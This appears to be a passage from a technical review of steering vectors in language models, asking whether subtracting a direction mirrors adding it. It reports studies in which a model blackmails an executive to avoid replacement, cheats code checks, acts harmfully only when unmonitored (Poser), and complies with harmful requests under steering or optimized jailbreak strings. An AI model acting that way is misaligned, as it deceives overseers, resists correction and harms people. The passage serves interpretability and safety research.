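The same question comes up when researchers edit a model's weights instead of its activations. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on dialogues that showed a high or low level of each Big Five trait. They subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones to get a vector for each level of each trait. The vector for high agreeableness therefore compares an agreeable model with the original one, and no disagreeable dialogue was used to define its negative end.

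Their trait scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, suggest how different the reverse of a trait can be from its opposite:

| Trait | Original model | Trained high | Trained low | Mirror image of "trained high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.69 | 1.33 | 3.79 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 4.48 | 1.95 | 1.12 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 4.38 | 2.20 | 0.76 |

The last column is the score that subtraction would give if it lowered the trait by as much as training raised it. For agreeableness, this would leave the model fairly agreeable, far from the score of the model trained to be disagreeable. For neuroticism, the score would fall below the bottom of the scale. Training for high neuroticism changed the model much more than training for low neuroticism, which left it almost the same as the original.

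### Emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used a contrast with neither neutral text nor a single opposite. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics. For each emotion, they averaged the residual stream over its stories, skipping the first 49 tokens of each. Then they subtracted the average over all emotions. If μₑ is the mean for emotion e and μ̄ the mean over all 171, the vector is

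vₑ = μₑ − μ̄.

The 171 vectors sum to zero, so each one is the negative of the sum of the others. Subtracting the calm vector is therefore the same as adding the other 170, including both "terrified" and "blissful". The researchers also removed the same set of directions from every vector, those along which activations vary a lot in unemotional text, but this leaves the sum at zero. The negative end of calm therefore depends on which emotions are on the list. If the list had more words for fear, subtracting calm would push the model further towards fear.

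Many of the 170 vectors partly cancel, and what remains may or may not be a recognizable opposite. Sofroniew and colleagues multiplied each vector by the matrix that turns the final activation into logits, which shows which words it directly makes more or less likely. These are some of the words most affected:

| Vector | More likely | Less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | relax, thought, enjoyed | desperate, swear words |
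| Desperate | desperate, urgent, bankrupt | pleased, amusing, enjoying |
| Sad | grief, tears, lonely | excited, excitement |
| Loving | loved, treasure | supposedly, presumably, allegedly |
| Surprised | shock, stun | dignity, tonight, glad |

The words at the negative end of the sadness direction express excitement, which is a sensible opposite. Those for "loving" express doubt rather than hatred, and those for "surprised" have no obvious theme. Subtracting the calm direction makes "desperate" more likely, but subtracting the desperate direction raises the probability of words for enjoyment more than words for calm. These are only the direct effects on the output. An edit made two-thirds of the way through the model also affects the output through the remaining layers.

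In one experiment, the researchers both raised and lowered a model's ratings of activities without using negative coefficients. They had the model choose between pairs of 64 activities and turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Then they added a vector while the model read half of the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. This resembles the third edit in the flattery example, where the researcher adds a vector for the opposite.

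#### Subtracting calm and adding desperate

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, describes steering in two tests of misconduct. In the first, the model works as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the emails that another AI system will replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased snapshot of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs, but the released model rarely does.

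Adding the desperate vector raised the blackmail rate from its 22% baseline, and adding the calm vector lowered it. The rate could rise by up to 78 percentage points but fall by only 22. Subtracting the calm vector produced particularly extreme answers, including "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL."

The second test gives the model programming tasks that it can't complete honestly but can pass by exploiting a weakness in how its code is checked. As before, adding the desperate direction increased cheating and adding the calm direction reduced it. Subtracting calm increased cheating by about as much as adding desperate, but the two edits produced very different text. With calm subtracted, the text included outbursts in capital letters, questions about whether the model was supposed to cheat, and celebration when the code passed. With desperate added, the model sometimes cheated without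 any sign of emotion, and its reasoning read as composed and methodical.

The equation for the vectors suggests why. Subtracting calm adds a mixture of every other emotion on the list, including excitement and joy, and gleeful celebration is not a typical sign of desperation. The cheating rate doesn't capture this difference because it measures only how often the model cheated. Two edits can therefore change a behavior score equally even when the negative end of one direction is quite different from the positive end of the other.

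Adding a moderate amount of the anger vector increased blackmail. With a large amount, the model instead told the whole company about the affair, which threw away its leverage. The blackmail score therefore fell at high coefficients even though the model behaved no better. A response curve can reverse direction because the model switches to misconduct that the score doesn't count, or because the text breaks down.

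Subtracting the nervous vector also increased blackmail. Anthropic suggests that this removed the model's hesitation and emboldened it. But the negative end of the nervous vector favors words such as "proud" and "glory", so the edit may have added boldness as well as removing nervousness. Offset ablation could separate these explanations. If holding the projection at its usual level on calm text increases blackmail, the loss of nervousness is enough to cause an increase. If blackmail increases only when the projection falls well below that level, the negative end probably has an additional effect.

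Researchers also disagree about what the vectors encode at either end. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that they may represent situations that tend to accompany an emotion rather than the emotion itself, because the method would find any direction that correlates with emotional stories. On this view, subtracting calm would act more like telling the model that it faces an emergency than like making it agitated. Both interpretations predict more blackmail and cheating, so the steering results don't favor either one.

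#### A replication with a high baseline

*Gemotions* repeats the blackmail test on Google's Gemma4-31B, with coefficients of 0.05 and −0.05 at layer 40:

| Edit | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Subtract calm | 91% |
| Add desperate | 89% |
| None | 86% |
| Add calm | 82% |

The conditions fall in the same order as in the results from Claude, and subtracting calm again has an effect similar to adding desperate. In log-odds, subtracting calm moves the score by 0.50 and adding it by 0.30, so subtraction is slightly stronger. However, each condition had only 100 runs, and even the largest gap, from 82% to 91%, could plausibly be chance. The replication is therefore weak evidence that the vectors have any effect and almost no evidence about asymmetry.

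### Features with a positive and a negative end

Sparse autoencoders that allow negative feature strengths offer another way to find out whether a direction has an opposite. Sparse autoencoders usually allow only non-negative strengths, so they need two features to represent a two-ended scale. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that this uses twice as many features and can split one coherent direction into two features that are never active together.

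*AbsTopK* (2025) allows features to have negative strengths. The standard TopK autoencoder keeps the k features with the largest positive strengths for each token and sets the rest to zero. AbsTopK keeps the k with the largest absolute strengths. If the strengths are 5, 2, −4 and −1 and k is 2, TopK keeps 5 and 2, while AbsTopK keeps 5 and −4. In four language models, AbsTopK did better than TopK and another common type of autoencoder on a suite of seven probing and steering tasks. Some of its features represented contrasting concepts at their positive and negative ends. AbsTopK also performed about as well as difference in means, or better, without needing labeled examples.

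Before subtracting such a feature to steer a model, a researcher can read the texts on which its strength is negative. If a sycophancy feature is strongly negative on harsh reviews, subtracting it moves the model's activations into a range they already occupy on some texts. If the feature is almost never negative, subtraction moves them into a range they rarely reach, as the first edit in the flattery example does.

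It isn't clear that signed features describe models better in general. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that AbsTopK reconstructed the activations of a small language model, Pythia-160M, and an image model less accurately than TopK did. This conflicts with the earlier results and may reflect differences in training. Signed features can also represent twice as many directions with the same number of parameters, so training may favor using both ends of a feature even when the concepts there are not opposites. Comparing the effects of subtracting signed features and features with only one active end would test whether the concepts are opposites better than reading their labels would.

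### Directions that detect a behavior but suppress it

Adding a direction sometimes suppresses the behavior it detects, unlike in the cases so far, where the positive end always represented the behavior. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found such directions in the outputs of individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. They call these directions inverted steering vectors.

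An inverted vector has to meet three conditions:

- It detects the concept well. The researchers measure this by the AUC, the probability that a random text with the concept has a higher projection than a random text without it.
- It has a large reversed effect. The highest average score at a negative coefficient, minus the lowest at a positive one, has to exceed a threshold.
- The score falls fairly steadily as the coefficient rises, which they check with a rank correlation.

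The researchers looked for vectors with reversed effects in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B, testing five concepts in each: corrigibility, wealth-seeking, myopia, refusal and truthfulness. They steered every head whose difference-in-means vector had an AUC of at least 0.85 (0.8 for truthfulness), using more than 40 coefficients between −200 and 200. They measured the reversed effect and its steadiness only over the range of coefficients where the model's output remained usable. For each of the 15 model–concept pairs, they selected the three vectors with the largest reversed effects and the three with the largest normal effects, then measured them again on new questions.

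One wealth-seeking vector in Qwen had an AUC of 0.97, so it separated the two kinds of text almost perfectly. Yet the score fell with every increase in the coefficient, with a total difference of 0.5 between the two sides. The experiment shows that inversion occurs in all 15 pairs, but because the researchers picked the most extreme vectors, it doesn't show how common inversion is among heads.

An inverted vector has the opposite of its intended effect on average over prompts, so changing its sign fixes it. This differs from the case where a vector works as intended on average but has the opposite effect on some prompts.

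#### Why a reversal is not a weak negative side

Reversing a direction swaps f(α) and f(−α) but leaves the asymmetry A(α) unchanged, because A(α) depends only on their sum and the baseline. For example, a vector that produces scores of 60, 50 and 40 at coefficients of −1, 0 and 1 is inverted, since adding it lowers the score, but its effects are symmetric because both changes are 10 points. If subtracting a vector barely changes a behavior, adding the reversed vector has the same small effect.

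A mixture of normal and inverted vectors can still make asymmetry look larger. Suppose one head raises a score by 3 when its vector is added and lowers it by 3 when its vector is subtracted, and an inverted head does the reverse with an effect of 2. Suppose also that disturbing the model costs 0.5 points under either sign:

| Signs | Score change after addition | Score change after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
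| As built | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| Inverted head flipped | +4.5 | −5.5 |

In the first row, the two heads' effects mostly cancel but the damage from disturbance doesn't, so subtraction looks three times as strong as addition. After the flip, the same damage makes subtraction look only about 1.2 times as strong.

Inference-time intervention, a widely used steering method, creates this kind of mixture because it selects the heads that detect a concept best and steers them all with the same sign. Torop and colleagues modified it to flip the sign for any head that seemed inverted.

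They test for inversion without generating any answers, by steering one head and recording how its vector changes the projections in later heads that also detect the concept. They divide each change by how much that projection normally varies between questions, fit a slope against the steering coefficient, and average the slopes. A negative average means adding the concept's vector in one head moves later heads towards their activations for text without the concept. The test classified 81% of the 90 selected vectors correctly.

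Flipping the suspected heads improved 27 of 30 experiments, which covered promotion and suppression for all 15 pairs. The gains ranged from 0.9% to 138%, and all three failures were in Qwen. Truthfulness in Gemma, scored from 0 to 1, is a good example:

| Method | Unedited | Promoting truthfulness | Suppressing truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sign for every head | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Suspected heads flipped | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

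With the same sign for every head, promoting truthfulness had no effect, and trying to suppress it raised it by 0.04, which could be noise. Both edits worked when the researchers flipped some signs, so the first result doesn't show that truthfulness is hard to suppress. The researchers chose the number of heads and the coefficient separately for each cell, so the table compares what each method can achieve, not equal amounts of addition and subtraction.

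Torop and colleagues treat the changes in later heads as a symptom of inversion rather than an explanation for it. One possible cause is a head that counteracts a concept. Its output would change strongly when the concept appears, making it a good detector, but would reduce the concept's effect on later layers. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of heads that write the negative of what they read, and the counterweights in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* behave similarly. It is still unknown whether this also happens with vectors in the residual stream, where most experiments on asymmetry took place.

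### Training a vector for both signs

A difference in means describes how two groups of activations differ, whether or not later layers use that difference. A vector can instead be trained to have the desired effect on the output both when added and when subtracted. If such a vector worked equally well both ways, that would suggest, but not prove, that the asymmetry of older vectors came from their directions and not from the model.

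That conclusion would be premature, because a direction can produce asymmetry only in combination with a nonlinearity, and training might find a direction that avoids the nonlinearity. A symmetric trained vector would still show that nothing in the model makes the behavior inherently harder to weaken than to strengthen.

#### Equal rewards for adding and subtracting

The method of Cao and colleagues, bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO), starts from questions with two complete answers, one showing the behavior and one showing its opposite. Let m(v) be the change in the log-ratio of their probabilities when the model runs with v added:

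m(v) = change in log[p(answer with the behavior) / p(opposite answer)].

At each training step, the method randomly either adds or subtracts the vector. The two losses are

addition: −log σ(βm(v)),  subtraction: −log σ(−βm(−v)),

where σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The first loss is small when addition favors the behavior, and the second is small when subtraction favors the opposite.

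For a given difference between βm(v) and βm(−v), these losses also push training toward a vector whose two signs have equally strong effects on log-odds. If βm(v) is 3 and βm(−v) is −3, the losses add up to 0.10. If the values are 5 and −1, the difference is still 6, but the losses add up to 0.32.

On Llama 2 7B, the trained vectors gave a wider range of control than difference in means for all of the AI personas tested. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 4. These are three of the behaviors, with the share of the available room that each edit used:

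| Behavior | Score at −1 | Unedited | Score at +1 | Room used by subtraction | Room used by addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 1.20 | 1.67 | 2.38 | 70% | 30% |
| Wealth-seeking | 1.25 | 1.46 | 1.89 | 46% | 17% |
| Accepting harmful changes to its goals | 1.30 | 1.50 | 1.62 | 40% | 5% |

Measured in points, subtraction is still weaker than addition for power-seeking and wealth-seeking, even though the losses favor equal effects. As a share of the room available on the scale, subtraction is stronger for all three behaviors. The baselines are near the bottom of the scale, where subtraction was also usually weaker with difference-in-means vectors, so a floor effect is enough to explain the weaker result in points. Measuring m(v) and m(−v) on new questions would be a better test because the log-ratio has no floor.

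Combining the wealth-seeking and power-seeking vectors shows the same limit. Adding both raised the power-seeking score to 2.67, from 2.38 with the power-seeking vector alone. Subtracting both lowered it only to 1.18, from 1.20 with the power-seeking vector alone. Side effects were small whether vectors were added or subtracted. MMLU accuracy was 45.9% without an edit and between 45.4% and 46.0% with one.

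The answers suggest that the negative end of the direction represents the opposite of a behavior as well as its absence. When asked whether it would want to be President of the United States, the unedited model answers that it wouldn't aspire to the role. With twice the power-seeking vector subtracted, it answers that wanting to be president isn't a good idea at all and includes a warning about the pressure. The unedited answer already expresses no ambition, so the subtraction adds an aversion to power. This makes sense because the training data contain answers that reject power.

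BiPO's results on harmful requests show how easily suppression can look specific when it isn't. Adding the trained vector made Llama 2 comply with 73% of requests, up from zero. To test subtraction, the researchers appended strings of text optimized to make the unedited model comply, which worked 16% of the time. Subtracting the vector reduced this to zero. But subtracting a difference-in-means vector built from free-form answers reduced it almost as much, to 3%, even though adding that vector had no effect on the original requests. The optimized strings may stop working after almost any change inside the model.

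#### Training for absence

Wu and colleagues' method, reference-free preference steering (RePS), uses an objective that treats the two signs differently. They argue that a vector for an unusual concept has to produce text that is very unlikely under the unedited model, such as an answer about programming that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. They suspect that BiPO keeps the steered model too close to the unedited one by measuring every change relative to it, so RePS drops that comparison.

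Each training example has an ordinary answer y and an answer c that contains the concept. If L(y) and L(c) are the log-probabilities of the two answers divided by their lengths, the method tries to increase

after addition: β₊L(c) − L(y),

after one-sided ablation: β₋L(y) − L(c).

Because one-sided ablation leaves projections below zero alone, the negative end in training is the absence of the concept, not its opposite.

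The weights β₊ and β₋ add another asymmetry. β₊ is the log-probability of the ordinary answer minus that of the answer with the concept, both from the unedited model, with a minimum of 1. β₋ reverses the subtraction and has the same minimum. If the ordinary answer has a log-probability of −40 and the answer with the concept has −100, β₊ is 60 and β₋ is 1. The method therefore puts much more weight on making an unlikely answer likely than on keeping an ordinary answer likely.

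The later tests of suppression by subtraction push projections below zero, beyond anything in training. Comparing RePS with training only to produce the concept gives some idea of whether the second half of the objective helped. All scores range from 0 to 2:

| Model | Producing, one-sided training | Producing, RePS | Suppressing, one-sided training | Suppressing, RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.663 | 0.756 | 1.211 | 1.205 |
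| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 0.788 | 0.892 | 1.154 | 1.100 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.219 | 1.230 | 0.912 | 1.035 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.228 | 1.269 | 0.940 | 1.031 |

RePS improved suppression more than production in the two larger models, but improved only production in the smaller ones. How well subtraction works in larger models therefore depends partly on which direction is subtracted. The gain may not come from the ablation term, though, because RePS also learns from pairs of answers and one-sided training doesn't. The vectors trained only to produce a concept also suppressed it reasonably well, so a direction can have a useful negative side without negative training. The production and suppression tests used different prompts, so comparing their scores can't measure the asymmetry.

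Some newer methods leave the negative side out of training. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) learn the coefficient together with the direction, which removes the need to search for a good coefficient afterwards. Each training step uses only the current coefficient, so reversing the sign of the vector means extrapolating beyond its training.

#### Vectors trained on one example

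*Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes training a vector on one prompt. A promotion vector maximizes the probability of a chosen sequence of words, and a suppression vector minimizes it. If both start at zero, the first training step moves them in exactly opposite directions. They can stop being exact opposites only because later steps take them through different regions of a nonlinear model.

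Minimizing the probability of a sequence doesn't specify what the model should write instead. In one example from the work, Gemma 2 2B tends to correct itself when someone starts its answer with a falsehood. If the answer opens by claiming that Albert Einstein is best known as a musician, the model continues with "Just kidding!" and says that he was a physicist. Both the trained vectors and a difference-in-means vector removed phrases like "Just kidding!" from every answer, but the model still switched to the correct facts, now without any warning.

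The most direct evidence that the choice of direction matters comes from Poser, a set of models for testing ways to detect deception. Half of the models are deceptive and choose harmful actions only when a prompt implies that nobody is monitoring them. The Poser paper computes a vector intended to control this choice, using difference in means on prompts where the models behaved well. Both adding and subtracting this vector made the deceptive models choose harmful actions.

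A vector trained on one harmless prompt did much better on one of these models. These are the shares of test prompts on which each edit changed the model's choice:

| Model's unedited choice | Choice changed by addition | Choice changed by subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 93.4% | 1.1% |
| Harmful | 15.9% | 83.4% |

Adding the direction made the model choose the harmful action on 93.4% of the prompts where it had behaved well, and subtracting it reversed 83.4% of the model's harmful choices. A floor or ceiling can't explain this gap, because each edit began from prompts on which the model always made the other choice, so either edit could have changed every choice.

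The remaining gap is small compared with the failure of the earlier vector, which pushed the model the same way whether it was added or subtracted. Most of the problem in this case was the choice of direction, since a vector trained on a single harmless prompt could move the model both ways. However, this was the best of several vectors, and their success depended a lot on the training prompt. Harmful choices also seem easier to disturb, since adding the vector reversed 15.9% of them, the opposite of its intended effect. This fragility may explain some of subtraction's success.
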